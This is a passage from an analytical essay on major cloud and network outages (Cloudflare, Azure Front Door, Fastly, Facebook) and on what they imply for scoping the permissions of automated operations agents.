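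Better testing reduces these defects but does not eliminate them. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a data file that used 21 input values, while the program reading it on customers' computers expected only 20. The file crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. The Hacker News (2024) reported that none of the tests had put a specific value in the 21st field, and CrowdStrike described the fault as "latent". *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) cites that outage and reports that some defects at Meta appear only under real traffic, with real data and real dependencies. Meta therefore runs health checks on every code and configuration change during its release. These include checks on other services that the change could harm, because the engineers making it may not know that those services depend on theirs.

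Even if any change might trigger an unknown defect, an agent can still be permitted to make changes, because the permission can limit how many machines act on a change before anyone checks the results. Suppose an agent makes 50 configuration changes a day, and one in 10,000 triggers an unknown defect. That is one failure every 200 days on average. If every change goes to 40 regions at once, each failure affects all 40. Sending changes to one region first doesn't make failures less frequent, but it limits each failure to that region if a health check catches it there.

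This works only if the failure appears during the wait. KL and colleagues note that some faults appear only after hours of traffic, and that longer waits delay other releases. Frequent false alarms also lead engineers to ignore the checks. Meta reduced its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% over one year, so even a well-maintained system stops some harmless changes.

An actor can sometimes see a warning sign even when it can't see the defect. Cloudflare had never used the kill switch on an "execute" rule, and Google's policy change was the first to reach the new quota code. An agent with access to the change history could have discovered the fact about Cloudflare. To discover the one about Google, it would also have had to know which code would read the policy and whether that code had ever run on similar data.

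## A database permission change: the Cloudflare outage of November 2025

The November outage, which had already prompted Cloudflare to review its global configuration system, began on the 18th with a change to database permissions. Thousands of services that depended on Cloudflare returned errors, including X, ChatGPT and Spotify, according to *The Internet Runs on Names* (2026). In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), called it the company's worst outage since 2019.

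Engineers made the change at 11:05 UTC. Prince puts the start of the outage at 11:20 in the main text of his account, but his timeline at the end puts the first errors on customer traffic at 11:28. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and every service had recovered by 17:06. *The Internet Runs on Names* gives the length of the outage as about six hours, which fits the period up to 17:06. Cloudflare later gave it as two hours and ten minutes, which may be a mistake because it is exactly an hour less than the time from 11:20 to 14:30.

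### How a grant changed a query's answer

Cloudflare keeps some of its data in ClickHouse, a database system that spreads tables over many servers, or nodes. Users query distributed tables in a database called "default". ClickHouse's *Distributed table engine* explains that distributed tables store no data themselves and pass queries on to other servers. The underlying tables that hold the data are in a second database, "r0".

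These passed-on queries ran under one shared system account. Engineers wanted each query to run under the account of the user who sent it, so that the database could apply that user's limits and one bad query would be less likely to affect other people. As part of this work, they gave users explicit access to the r0 tables. Users could already read that data through "default", so nobody gained access to new data.

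The grant changed which table descriptions users could see. According to ClickHouse's documentation, a user with any permission on a table can see its description, including its columns. ClickHouse keeps these descriptions in system tables, and a query to those tables returns only the entries the user has a right to see.

One program used those descriptions to build a file for Bot Management, the Cloudflare product that estimates whether a request came from a person or an automated program. A machine-learning model produces the estimate, and the file lists the model's features, which are the traits of a request that it uses. To get the list, the program queried the name and type of every column in a table called http_requests_features, without specifying a database. The query had returned only the columns in "default", but after the grant it also returned those in r0. The results were sorted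 by name, so for a table with columns A and B, they would have changed from "A, B" to "A, A, B, B".

The file normally held about 60 features. The software that read it allocated memory for at most 200, and the new file exceeded that limit. Prince writes in one place that the file doubled in size and in another that the rows more than doubled. Doubling would give only about 120 features, and he doesn't explain the more than threefold increase needed to pass 200. An engineer who had foreseen the duplicates might well have expected 120 features and judged the limit safe.

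### What each permission check would have seen

Cloudflare hasn't published the permissions involved, but every step was normal work for the person or program that carried it out. The table shows what a check on each resource would have tested.

| Step | What the check tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers grant users access to the r0 tables | whether the engineers may grant it | which programs list those tables' columns |
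| The file builder asks for the columns | whether its account may read the list | that the answer is now longer |
| The file builder writes the feature file | whether it may write that file | the duplicates and the number of features |
| The distribution system copies the file to the whole network | whether it may update those machines | whether any machine has loaded the file safely |
| The proxy, which handles customers' traffic, loads the file | whether it may read the file | the proxy's limit of 200 features |

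All five checks would have passed. For the first step, ClickHouse sensibly lets users grant only permissions that they hold and have the right to pass on. This rule limits how much access they can give away, but not what other programs do with the longer list.

In the earlier notation, W(a) contains only the access settings of some database tables, while R(a) includes Cloudflare's whole network. The engineers didn't need permission to change the feature file, because the file builder had that permission and rebuilt the file every five minutes. An audit of the engineers' own rights would not have listed the file. Damage can spread this way through any resource that software builds from another.

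The second step also differs from an ordinary permission check because the database used the account's permissions to decide which rows to return, as well as whether to answer at all. Changing those permissions therefore changes the data received by a program that reads such a list.

Engineers could easily miss this link. *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts* (2026) describes incidents in which engineers overlooked an affected item because nothing in the source code connected it to the change. It lists shared data schemas (descriptions of table layouts) as one place where this happens. Searching a project's history for items that usually change together can reveal some of these links, but not links between items that have never changed together.

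A check of the file's contents would have worked much better. *Questions for Cloudflare*, by Entropic Thoughts, treats the feature file as a protocol between two services and asks whether anyone had specified it or tracked whether both sides followed it. A written rule of "no duplicates and at most 200 features" would have stopped the file at the third step. Cloudflare needed to send the file out quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. But a commenter on Hacker News pointed out that a test machine could have tried loading each file first, well within the five minutes between builds (gucci-on-fleek et al., 2025).

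### A rollout staged by database node

Cloudflare released the grant gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time. Each feature file came from a query on one part of the cluster and went to every machine in the network, so the whole network got a bad file when the query ran on an updated node and a good file otherwise. The gradual release would have limited the damage if the fault had affected the nodes themselves.

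Suppose 10% of the nodes have the grant and each query runs on a node chosen at random. In a release staged by proxy machine, 10% of the network would fail. In Cloudflare's arrangement, the whole network fails about 10% of the time. If *p* is the share of updated nodes and *n* the number of files built, the chance of at least one bad file is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At 12 files an hour, with *p* held at 10%, that comes to about 72% in the first hour.

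Staging the change by database node also didn't let engineers usefully compare machines with and without it, as they can in an ordinary staged rollout. Every proxy received the same file, and the updated nodes were answering queries correctly, so a health check on them would probably have passed.

Engineers therefore have to stage a rollout across the machines that the change can break, which may not be the machines they are changing. Staging by database node did not address any of the three kinds of spread that Cloudflare distinguishes in its later plan, which are spread across regions, across customer groups, and from one product to an unrelated one.

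As with Google's quota code, a change can pass its early rollout stages without errors and still fail later. In December 2025, Microsoft changed the databases behind a service that lets staff activate administrator roles. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records that the change passed through several groups of customers without errors. It then reached a group with a heavier workload, and failures began more than two days later. The change had made each request use more resources, but the service's overload protection counted only the number of requests, so it never activated. In this case, the staged rollout did limit the damage to some customers.

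### Why engineers suspected an attack

Because good and bad files alternated, Cloudflare's network kept failing and recovering. Engineers suspected an attack because internal faults rarely behave like this, Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks, and its status page, which runs outside its own infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. Hochstein notes in *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) that unstable symptoms are generally much harder to diagnose than steady ones. The symptoms became steady only when every node had the grant and every file was therefore bad.

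An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers were not confident that the feature file was the trigger until 13:37. In the meantime they tried several defensive measures. Prince said in the gucci-on-fleek discussion that they had disabled WARP in London because they wrongly believed an attack was coming through the service, which carries users' traffic through Cloudflare's network. That made the outage worse for users there.

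An operations agent could make the same mistake. It could also misread the alternation between good and bad files. If it tries a repair just before a good file arrives, the network recovers and the repair appears to have worked. An agent that judges its actions by whether errors stop within a minute or two could easily record the wrong cause.

One reader asked why Cloudflare hadn't begun by reversing recent changes, even those that seemed unrelated. Microsoft's engineers did this in their December incident. They rolled back the database change although they hadn't connected it to the failures, and the service recovered. At Cloudflare, reversing the grant would presumably have made the next files good again.

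Entropic Thoughts argues that Cloudflare's engineers already had the controls to fix the problem and lacked only information about what was wrong. That seems mostly right, given how long the diagnosis took, but Prince said that once they understood the cause, they had no way to insert a good file into the distribution queue, and that they then had to restart processes around the world to clear the bad one. Cloudflare also found that its own security systems had kept staff from tools they needed.

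### Two proxies, two kinds of failure

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2. Boulton, Goldsmith and colleagues reported in *Cloudflare just got faster and more secure, powered by Rust* (September 2025) that most customers were already on FL2. Both proxies received the bad file.

FL2 checked the number of features and found too many, but its code crashed on that error, so visitors got an error page. The old proxy can normally take over requests that FL2 can't process, but that didn't prevent the errors.

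The old proxy kept running and returned no errors, but it failed to calculate bot scores and gave every request a score of zero, which marks a request as automated. Customers whose rules blocked bots therefore turned away large numbers of real visitors. Customers who didn't use the score in their rules noticed no change.

The old version of the proxy did less damage overall, and engineers reduced the impact on two Cloudflare products at 13:05 by moving them back to it. But its failure would have been harder to detect, because a monitor that counts server errors would have recorded none. An agent that tested a change only by watching for errors could have concluded that the old proxy was working while customers' own rules were blocking their visitors.

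The new proxy's failure spread through all three kinds of dependence described at the start. The proxy read the bad file. Workers KV, the data store that had also failed in June, depended on the proxy, and Cloudflare's login product depended on Workers KV. Cloudflare's debugging tools, which add details to each crash report, used so much processor time that they slowed other requests on the same machines.

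Many customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard to change their settings because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's check that visitors are human, which had also failed. After the good file went out, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard again until about 15:30.

Cloudflare concluded that customers would probably have noticed nothing if the proxy had used safe default values or let traffic through without a proper score. Cloudflare has since reported that its systems would now reject such a file and keep using the old one.

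### Tightening access can break things too

Security reviews of permission changes usually look for people or programs that gain too much access. The Cloudflare change would have looked good in such a review because it was meant to give finer control and protect users better from one another, even though its effects spread very widely.

Microsoft had a similar failure on 2 February 2026, this time because software removed access. A recurring job was meant to turn off anonymous access to storage accounts, which lets anyone read their contents without logging in. According to Microsoft's preliminary review, faulty data about which accounts to target made the job turn it off for some accounts that needed it. Many of these accounts held small add-on programs that virtual machines download while starting up, so customers in several regions couldn't create or expand groups of machines. Microsoft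 had deployed the job region by region, but the data fault made it change accounts in all regions within a short time.

When engineers restored access, the backlog of work overloaded the service in the eastern United States that gives machines their login identities, and retries spread the overload to the west. The preliminary review put the start at 19:46 UTC, and Singal reported an outage of more than 10 hours. Azure's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2026) later put the start earlier, at 18:03, which makes the outage just over 12 hours long.

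Companies are likely to give agents the job of removing unneeded permissions, because cloud accounts hold so many of them and checking them by hand is tedious. An agent that can only remove access can't use that right to steal data, but it can stop any system that depends on the access. The agent can search the access logs for recent use before removing a permission, but a permission needed only for a yearly recovery exercise may not appear there.

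Grants like Cloudflare's are harder to check because the danger depends on how other programs interpret a longer list. While writing the public account, Prince and his colleagues had to ask their engineers, "how could a database permission change impact query results?" An agent that had read ClickHouse's manual could have answered in general terms, but it would also have needed to know about the file builder's query. It could look for such queries by making the grant on one node, running the cluster's regular queries there and on an unchanged node, and comparing the results. If those queries had included the file builder's, the duplicate columns would have shown up immediately.

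## One customer's settings: the Azure Front Door outages of October 2025

Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service, failed twice in October 2025 after customers changed their own settings. A cloud provider's customers can normally edit only what belongs to them. Their permissions are much narrower than those of Cloudflare's engineers, who administered the databases they changed in November.

Azure Front Door is a content delivery network. Uptime Institute's *What the Azure outage revealed about internet fragility* (2025) describes such a network as a worldwide layer between users and applications that accepts each connection at a nearby site and carries it over one private network. The main account of both outages is *Azure Front Door* (2025), by three Microsoft managers, Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla. They write that the service runs at more than 210 sites, called edge sites, and has hundreds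 of thousands of customers. Many of Microsoft's own services also receive their traffic through Azure Front Door.

### From a customer's setting to every edge site

Suppose a shop wants to send all requests for product videos to a separate group of servers. Someone at the shop edits a routing rule, and Azure Front Door's control plane translates the rule into metadata that the edge servers can use. The metadata goes to every edge site because any site may receive the shop's visitors.

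A change to a customer's settings rolls out in stages, starting with a few test sites. A protection system called ConfigShield lets the rollout continue only while error rates and response times stay within strict limits. In October 2025, the full rollout took about five to ten minutes, which customers of such networks expect. Microsoft rolled out its own changes far more slowly. New versions of the service's software took two to three weeks, and daily updates to its security data included waits of more than 12 hours.

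Each edge server then handles the new settings in this order:

1. A master process, which manages the other processes on the server, loads them.
2. Worker processes, which handle visitors' requests, switch to the new settings. Requests already in progress finish on the old ones.
3. The server reports success to the rollout system.
4. The master process frees the memory that held the old settings.

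The outage of 9 October began with a crash at step 1, and the outage of 29 October with a crash at step 4.

### A clean-up that went around the protection

On 7 October, a customer's configuration change triggered a defect in the control plane, which produced faulty metadata. ConfigShield blocked the metadata, which did no harm for two days. Engineers then began clearing the stuck metadata by hand, and their clean-up bypassed ConfigShield. The metadata spread to the next group of sites, where it triggered a latent defect in the edge servers' software.

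According to Azure's review, the clean-up began at 07:30 UTC and customers were first affected at 07:50. Engineers traced the crashes to the defect at 09:04, and availability had fully recovered by 12:50. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that the crashes interrupted 26% of the service's data-plane resources in the affected regions, mainly Europe and Africa. Microsoft later described the 26% as a share of edge sites worldwide. That is probably a mistake, because ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025) found other regions largely unaffected. The service redirected traffic from the failed sites to working ones, which then became overloaded.

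The repair caused another outage the same day. According to Redmond Magazine's *Back-to-Back Azure Portal Outages Expose Front Door Weaknesses* (2025), scripts had rerouted some traffic for the Azure Portal, the website where customers manage their cloud resources, around Azure Front Door. The scripts used an old version of Microsoft's programming interface that had no field for one of the current settings, so their updates deleted that setting. Azure Front Door then wrongly treated working endpoints as unhealthy and stopped sending traffic to them. An operations agent with outdated tools could likewise delete a setting that its tools don't show.

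Companies might readily give an agent the job of clearing stuck items. On 9 October the metadata was stuck because the protection was working, and an agent told to clear a backlog might not check what caused it. CRN reports that Microsoft first responded by tightening its operating procedures. Tiwari and colleagues write that Microsoft's tools now also prevent a bypass, and that every clean-up must pass through the same stages and health checks as an ordinary change. For an agent, enforcement in the tools seems much safer than a written procedure, which the agent may misread or never load.

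### A crash after the last health check

The outage of 29 October started when two versions of the control plane processed a series of customer configuration changes and together produced metadata that the edge servers couldn't handle properly. Tiwari and colleagues don't say whether one customer made all the changes. New control-plane software takes weeks to roll out, so two versions can run side by side for much of that time, and a customer has no reason to know which one handles a given edit.

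A permission check evaluates each request separately, so it could not have detected a fault that depended on the order of several changes and the software versions that processed them. Testing only the final change might also have missed it.

The metadata loaded without trouble, the workers served traffic with it, and the servers reported success. The crash came during the clean-up at step 4, because of a latent defect in reference counting, the bookkeeping that tracks whether anything still uses a piece of memory. Let *d* be the delay between a server's report of success and its crash, and *w* the time from that report to the last health check that covers the server. The checks can catch the fault only if

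*d* < *w*.

The rollout took five to ten minutes, so *w* was at most about ten minutes for the first sites and close to zero for the last. More stages would have helped only by making the rollout longer. Microsoft has since lengthened the rollout by adding stages and waiting longer between them, and has also reduced *d*. Servers now finish all configuration work before they report success, and faults of this kind show up within ten seconds at each stage.

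ThousandEyes, measuring from outside, found failures around the world with no regional pattern, and some sites kept working while nearby ones failed. Some connections ended within about 10 milliseconds, which suggested that the edge servers were rejecting them rather than overloaded. Spreading servers over many regions gave no protection because they all received their configuration from the same system.

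The affected products included the Azure Portal, Azure SQL Database and parts of Entra ID, Microsoft's login service. Kroger and Alaska Airlines reported problems, and CRN cites a report that the Scottish Parliament suspended voting.

### When "last known good" is bad

After each completed rollout, Azure Front Door saved the configuration as the "last known good" copy for automatic rollbacks. On 29 October the rollout completed before the crashes began, so the saved copy included the incompatible metadata, and an automatic rollback would have restored the fault.

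"Good" meant only that the configuration had passed the health checks so far. InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* reports that engineers blocked all configuration changes at 17:30 UTC and began deploying a "last known good" configuration at 17:40. They presumably used an earlier or corrected copy. Microsoft has since made it easier to return to any previous snapshot, which also suggests that the newest snapshot was unusable.

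The edge servers also lost a second kind of saved copy, a local cache of customers' settings already translated into the form each server's processes use. Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in the second part of *Azure Front Door*, explain that a server could use this cache to recover from a master-process crash in about an hour. On 29 October a defect in the recovery process marked the cache as invalid. The servers then took about 4.5 hours to fetch and translate the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers again, including customers who had no visitors that day.

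The outage lasted from 15:41 UTC until 00:05 the next day, or nearly eight and a half hours. Microsoft then kept customers' configuration changes blocked until 5 November while it added safeguards.

Saved copies worked much better on 30 September 2026, when a surge of updates overloaded the control plane for some of Azure's network gateways. According to Microsoft, gateways that had restarted couldn't fetch their configuration, and after about 30 minutes they loaded their saved copies and reconnected. Those copies were sound because the control plane had stopped responding and had not sent out bad data. But the health checks failed in a similar way to those in October 2025. They marked gateways as healthy before their configuration was back, so the update went ahead on the backup gateways too early.

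An operations agent that saves a snapshot whenever its last change appears to work can have the same problem. If the fault takes an hour to appear and the agent checks for five minutes, every snapshot from that hour contains the fault. Keeping older snapshots helps if the agent doesn't overwrite them. Microsoft now runs some of its critical services on a separate fleet with a day-old configuration, which leaves far more time for a delayed fault to appear. However, this fallback lacks recent changes, including security fixes.

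### Did a customer cause it?

Microsoft's preliminary review attributed the outage to "an inadvertent tenant configuration change" ("tenant" is Microsoft's word for a customer). Combs (2025), in *Azure outage*, took this to mean that a customer had triggered the outage. But the review was unclear on this point, because a passage quoted by The Stack traces the trigger to a faulty process for deploying tenant configuration, which would be Microsoft's fault.

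Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), a notice from an affected company, summarises Microsoft's later conclusion that the customer changes were valid and that Microsoft's own software turned them into incompatible metadata. The changes did set off the outage, but customers made them intentionally and correctly, so the word "inadvertent" doesn't fit.

The explanation of the failed safeguard changed too. According to the preliminary review, a software defect had let the deployment bypass safety validation. Tiwari and colleagues write that the health checks ran and passed, and that the crash came afterwards. Their account is better because it identifies the step that failed and explains why the checks missed it. They also describe a bypass, but it happened on 9 October.

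### Fastly, June 2021

Fastly, another content delivery network, had failed in much the same way four years earlier. On 12 May 2021, it began deploying software with a bug that only a specific customer configuration could trigger, under specific circumstances. On 8 June, a customer made a valid change that met those conditions, and 85% of Fastly's network began returning errors, according to *Summary of June 8 outage*, Rockwell's account for the company. Fortune (2021) lists Amazon, Reddit, the BBC and the *New York Times* among the sites that went down, and attributes the outage to "the actions of a single person".

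Fastly's monitoring detected the disruption within a minute. Engineers took another 39 minutes to find the customer's configuration, then disabled it. Rockwell writes that 95% of the network was working normally within 49 minutes, although in his timeline services were only beginning to recover at that point. Either way, Fastly recovered far sooner than Azure Front Door, where servers needed hours to rebuild their settings after the bad metadata was removed.

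Rockwell doesn't blame the customer. He writes that Fastly should have anticipated the outage even though the conditions for it were so specific.

### What isolation between customers covered

Azure's permissions limit each customer to its own Front Door settings, and nothing in Microsoft's description of the outages suggests that any customer exceeded that limit. For each change, W(a) was part of the customer's configuration and S was roughly the customer's account, but R(a) included every Azure Front Door customer. A narrower S would have been of little use, since a customer who can't change its own website's routing can't really use the service.

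In this class of action, a customer changes settings that belong only to it, but the program that reads them also serves other customers. If the settings make the program crash, those other customers lose service.

Microsoft notes in its guide to isolation in Azure that sharing infrastructure cuts costs but can put a customer's sensitive applications on the same hardware as a malicious user's. The usual protection is to give each customer a separate virtual machine or separate hardware. Tiwari and colleagues call those methods impractical at edge sites, where thousands of customers share each server. So although customers were isolated from one another when they edited their settings, one master process on each server loaded all of those settings.

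An AI agent that manages one company's website could trigger the same kind of outage with permissions that a security reviewer would accept. Neither the agent nor the company could check for the danger in advance, because the defect is in the provider's code and other customers' settings are private. Only the provider can reduce this risk to other customers, and Microsoft's lasting fixes are all changes to its own systems and procedures.

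### Microsoft's remedies

Microsoft fixed the defects behind both outages and changed how edge servers load new configurations. If a server's master process crashes, its worker processes now keep serving traffic with their existing configuration. Each server also runs an extra process, known inside Microsoft as Food Taster, which handles no customer traffic and loads every new configuration first. If Food Taster crashes or rejects the configuration, no other process loads it. Otherwise, the master process loads it and then tells the workers to do the same.

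| Measure | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers finish configuration work before reporting success | in place | in place |
| Food Taster | due in January 2026 | in place |
| Time for a customer's change to reach every site | about 45 minutes | about 20 minutes, with 15 expected by the end of April |
| Recovery when servers must reload everything | about an hour | about an hour, with under 10 minutes due in April |
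| Division of the service into small cells, so that one customer's settings can't affect others | due in June 2026 | due in June 2026 |

In a test in January 2026, engineers deliberately sent a faulty customer configuration to the servers. Food Taster crashed as intended, the system stopped the update within about five seconds, and no customer traffic was affected. This is good evidence that the system can stop faults that appear while a server loads its settings. However, Tiwari and colleagues write that some latent bugs appear only with particular patterns of customer traffic, and Food Taster could miss those because it handles no traffic.

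The planned faster recovery should limit some of the remaining damage. Each server will load the settings of customers who regularly get traffic at its site, and will load another customer's settings only when a request for that customer arrives. Most sites would then never load a faulty configuration from an inactive customer, and if a site did, only one worker should fail.

The slower rollouts delay new firewall rules, which are part of a customer's configuration. In December, a company under attack had to wait about 45 minutes for a new rule to protect it at every site, compared with ten minutes or less before the outages.

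## Internet routes: the Cloudflare outage of February 2026

On 20 February 2026, a clean-up program deleted the records that kept some Cloudflare customers' addresses reachable, and those customers dropped off the internet. They had not changed anything, unlike the Azure Front Door customers who set off the October outages by editing their own settings. Haranas (2026) includes the outage in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, although Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, thought it had a smaller impact than Cloudflare's earlier ones.

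### What a route announcement does

The internet consists of separately run networks. Routers have no central directory of which network serves which addresses, so each network announces to its neighbours the blocks of addresses, called prefixes, to which it can deliver traffic. The neighbours pass the announcements on, and routers build their lists of routes from them. *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, by Martinho and Strickx, describes the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange these announcements.

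Suppose a company in Lisbon owns the 256 addresses that begin with 203.0.113, and only one provider announces them. If the provider withdraws the announcement, its neighbours delete the route and pass the withdrawal on. Some routers briefly try longer paths they still have listed, but those all lead to the same provider and soon disappear too. Visitors in both Lisbon and Tokyo then can't reach the company, even though its servers are running normally. Spreading the servers over several regions doesn't help if they all use the withdrawn addresses.

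Cloudflare announces most of its services' addresses from many data centres at once, a method called anycast. Anycast brings visitors to a nearby site but, as Cloudflare (2025) acknowledges, a mistake in an announcement can cause a global outage. Customers can also have their own addresses announced this way through a service called Bring Your Own IP (BYOIP). Cloudflare was announcing 4,306 BYOIP prefixes at the time of the outage, according to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026). It managed them through a database called the Addressing API, and every change to that database took effect across its network immediately.

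### A filter with no value

Customers regularly ask Cloudflare to remove a prefix from the service, and staff used to do this by hand. Cloudflare considered this risky because the manual work was so close to live systems. Under Code Orange, the safety programme that followed the outages of late 2025, engineers replaced it with a task that would regularly look for prefixes awaiting deletion and delete them.

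The task asked the Addressing API for a list of prefixes and included the "pending_delete" filter without a value. The programmers evidently expected the filter's name alone to switch it on, but the server limited the list to prefixes awaiting deletion only if the filter's value was non-empty text. Because the value was empty, the server returned every BYOIP prefix.

| Filter in the request | Value the server reads | What it returns |
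|---|---|---|
| pending_delete=true | "true" | prefixes awaiting deletion |
| pending_delete=false | "false" | prefixes awaiting deletion |
| pending_delete | empty | all BYOIP prefixes |
| no filter | empty | all BYOIP prefixes |

Nobody sent a request with the flag set to "false", but the result follows from the code that Tuber and Trumic published. They concede that treating the flag as text made it hard for either program to interpret.

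Hochstein at first thought the programmer had made the common mistake of forgetting the filter, like writing a database delete command without the clause that selects which rows to delete. He then saw that the filter was there but that the two programs used different conventions for writing it. That would be harder to catch in a review, because a reviewer checking whether there was a filter would have seen that there was.

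Cloudflare tested the steps a customer takes to remove a prefix, and those steps worked. It didn't test a program changing customers' data without their request, and the data in its test environment wasn't realistic enough to expose the fault.

### Fifty minutes of deletions

The task started at 17:56 UTC, ten minutes after Cloudflare finished releasing it, and treated everything on the list as due for deletion. Engineers began investigating at 18:13 because of failures on the website of Cloudflare's public DNS resolver. By the time they stopped the task at 18:46, it had withdrawn about 1,100 prefixes, roughly a quarter of the total.

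The damage stopped there because the task withdrew prefixes one at a time, at an average of about 22 a minute. At that pace, the whole list of 4,306 would have taken about three and a quarter hours. Cloudflare doesn't describe the pace as a deliberate safeguard. If the task had deleted the list with a single command, every prefix could have been gone before anyone noticed a problem. Collins and Hicks write in *When the Cloud Goes Down* that the task removed effectively the whole table, but their own count of 1,100 and Cloudflare's figures contradict this.

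Laravel Cloud, which hosts web applications, was one of the affected customers. Laravel (2026) reports that its monitoring detected the failure at 18:42, four minutes before engineers stopped the task. Its applications and databases kept running and lost no data, but users couldn't reach some of the applications or the control panel. Collins and Hicks point out that affected companies had good reason to check their own systems first, because from outside the addresses appear to belong to the customer, not Cloudflare.

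Where the task had only withdrawn a prefix, the customer could usually announce it again from Cloudflare's dashboard, and Cloudflare published instructions at 19:19. Laravel tried this at about 19:40 but found the option locked, so it had to wait for Cloudflare until 21:57. By about 20:20, Cloudflare had restored roughly 800 prefixes. For the remaining 300 or so, the task had also deleted the records that assign a prefix to a Cloudflare product. Engineers restored these manually by sending a configuration update to every machine on the network, and finished at 23:03. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, which is an hour less.

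### Too many prefixes, and too much depending on each

Two separate faults combined in this outage. One was a selector that fails open, meaning it matches everything when its condition is empty. It expanded W(a), the set of resources the task wrote, from the prefixes awaiting deletion to every prefix on the list. This was a scoping failure because the task deleted records it was not meant to delete.

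The other factor was the wide reach of a route change. The task had no access to Laravel's applications, which were not in Cloudflare's database, but they went offline because traffic could not reach them without a route. This kind of nonlocal side effect doesn't require a faulty selector. If the filter had worked and an employee had marked one wrong prefix for deletion, one customer would still have gone offline worldwide. If the task had only sent reminder emails, the empty filter would have produced thousands of unwanted emails but no outage.

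A narrower permission might have helped with the selector. Cloudflare hasn't published the task's permissions, but they presumably covered every customer's prefixes, since any customer might ask for a removal. The published code shows that prefixes awaiting deletion have their own table. Cloudflare could perhaps have allowed the task to delete only the prefixes listed there, so that the database would have rejected any other prefix deletions. The task would still have needed permission to delete related records stored elsewhere.

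Cloudflare plans to address both faults. It will standardise the format of requests so that software can reject malformed ones, and it has promised a circuit breaker for withdrawals that are too fast or too broad. It will also release changes to customers' addresses gradually, from snapshots that engineers can quickly reverse. In spring 2026, Cloudflare announced that Code Orange was complete and reported that most internal configuration changes now go out in stages. The announcement discussed the outages of November and December 2025 but did not mention February's outage or the circuit breaker.

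An operations agent that writes its own requests could easily make the same filtering mistake, probably more often than a script that engineers have tested. But an agent can also check the response before acting on it. If it expects a few prefixes and receives 4,306, it has a good reason to stop and ask.

Another Cloudflare selector had failed open four weeks earlier. Herdes and Strickx (2026) explain in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* that a router in Miami had rules to announce a route if it was both internal and on a list for the Bogotá data centre. Cloudflare no longer needed to announce the Bogotá routes from Miami, so its automation removed the list from the rules. This left only the condition that a route be internal, which matched every route that Cloudflare shares within its network for IPv6, the newer form of internet address. The edit made the rules far broader, although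 it only deleted text and looked harmless.

The router then announced routes that Cloudflare had learned from other networks, including Meta's. Some traffic for those networks went to Miami, where it congested Cloudflare's links, and firewalls discarded up to 12 gigabits of it per second. The automation had run on only one router, but the leak lasted 25 minutes and harmed companies that had no part in the change. Cloudflare planned to add automatic checks for empty conditions in new routing rules.

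### An offline test location

Route changes can cause global outages even without a faulty selector. On 6 June 2025, Cloudflare accidentally attached the prefixes of its public DNS resolver, 1.1.1.1, to a service it was still preparing. The mistake had no effect until 14 July, when engineers added an offline test location to the unused service. This triggered a worldwide refresh of Cloudflare's routes. The refresh assigned the resolver's prefixes only to the offline location, so every working data centre withdrew them.

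Traffic to the resolver began to fall within four minutes, and the outage lasted 62 minutes. For many users, almost the whole internet seemed to be down because their devices couldn't look up domain names. Several engineers had reviewed the change, but the older system that managed these routes couldn't release it in stages. Neither the new service nor the test location carried customer traffic, so the change looked safe, as did Cloudflare's later decision to turn off its firewall testing tool.

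While Cloudflare's routes were missing, an announcement of one of the same prefixes by another network, Tata Communications India, became visible. Cloudflare says this didn't cause the outage. But it shows that traffic for a withdrawn route can be sent to the wrong network as well as dropped. Restoring the old configuration brought traffic back to only about 77% of its earlier level, because about 23% of the servers had already removed the addresses from their own settings.

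### Facebook, October 2021: losing the way back in

Facebook's services, including WhatsApp and Instagram, disappeared from the internet on 4 October 2021. Martinho and Strickx, observing from Cloudflare's network, found that the name facebook.com stopped working at about 15:50 UTC and returned at 21:20.

Facebook (2021) traced the outage to routine maintenance on its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. An engineer or a program (Facebook doesn't specify which) issued a command intended to assess available capacity, but it disconnected the entire backbone. Facebook's tool for auditing such commands should have blocked this one, but failed to because of a bug.

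Facebook's DNS servers were in smaller facilities around the world, and each was designed to withdraw its own routes automatically if it couldn't reach the data centres. This rule is sensible when one facility has a bad connection, because users' lookups then go to another. But with the backbone down, every facility lost contact with the data centres at once. The DNS servers were still working, but they all withdrew their routes, so nobody could reach them. *Facebook Outage of 2021* notes that one address for facebook.com remained reachable for much of the outage, but people couldn't look it up because stored copies of Facebook's DNS answers expired after 300 seconds.

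The outage also affected other companies. Apps and users kept retrying, and Martinho and Strickx reported that DNS resolvers worldwide handled 30 times more queries than usual. The extra load could have slowed lookups for unrelated websites.

Facebook's engineers couldn't repair the backbone remotely. The failure had cut off both their normal and backup access to the data centres, and the loss of DNS had broken many of their diagnostic tools. Facebook sent people to the sites, where physical security slowed them down. Once they had restored the backbone, they brought services back gradually because a sudden return of traffic could have caused new crashes or overloaded electrical systems. They had practised this kind of recovery in drills, but never for the loss of the whole backbone.

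Facebook didn't identify the command or explain why the backup access also failed. A contributor to NANOG (2021), a mailing list for network operators, asked about both the day after the outage. Knowing the command would help in setting agents' permissions, because a company that lets an agent run diagnostic commands without approval relies on those commands changing nothing. Facebook's command was also meant only to assess the network.

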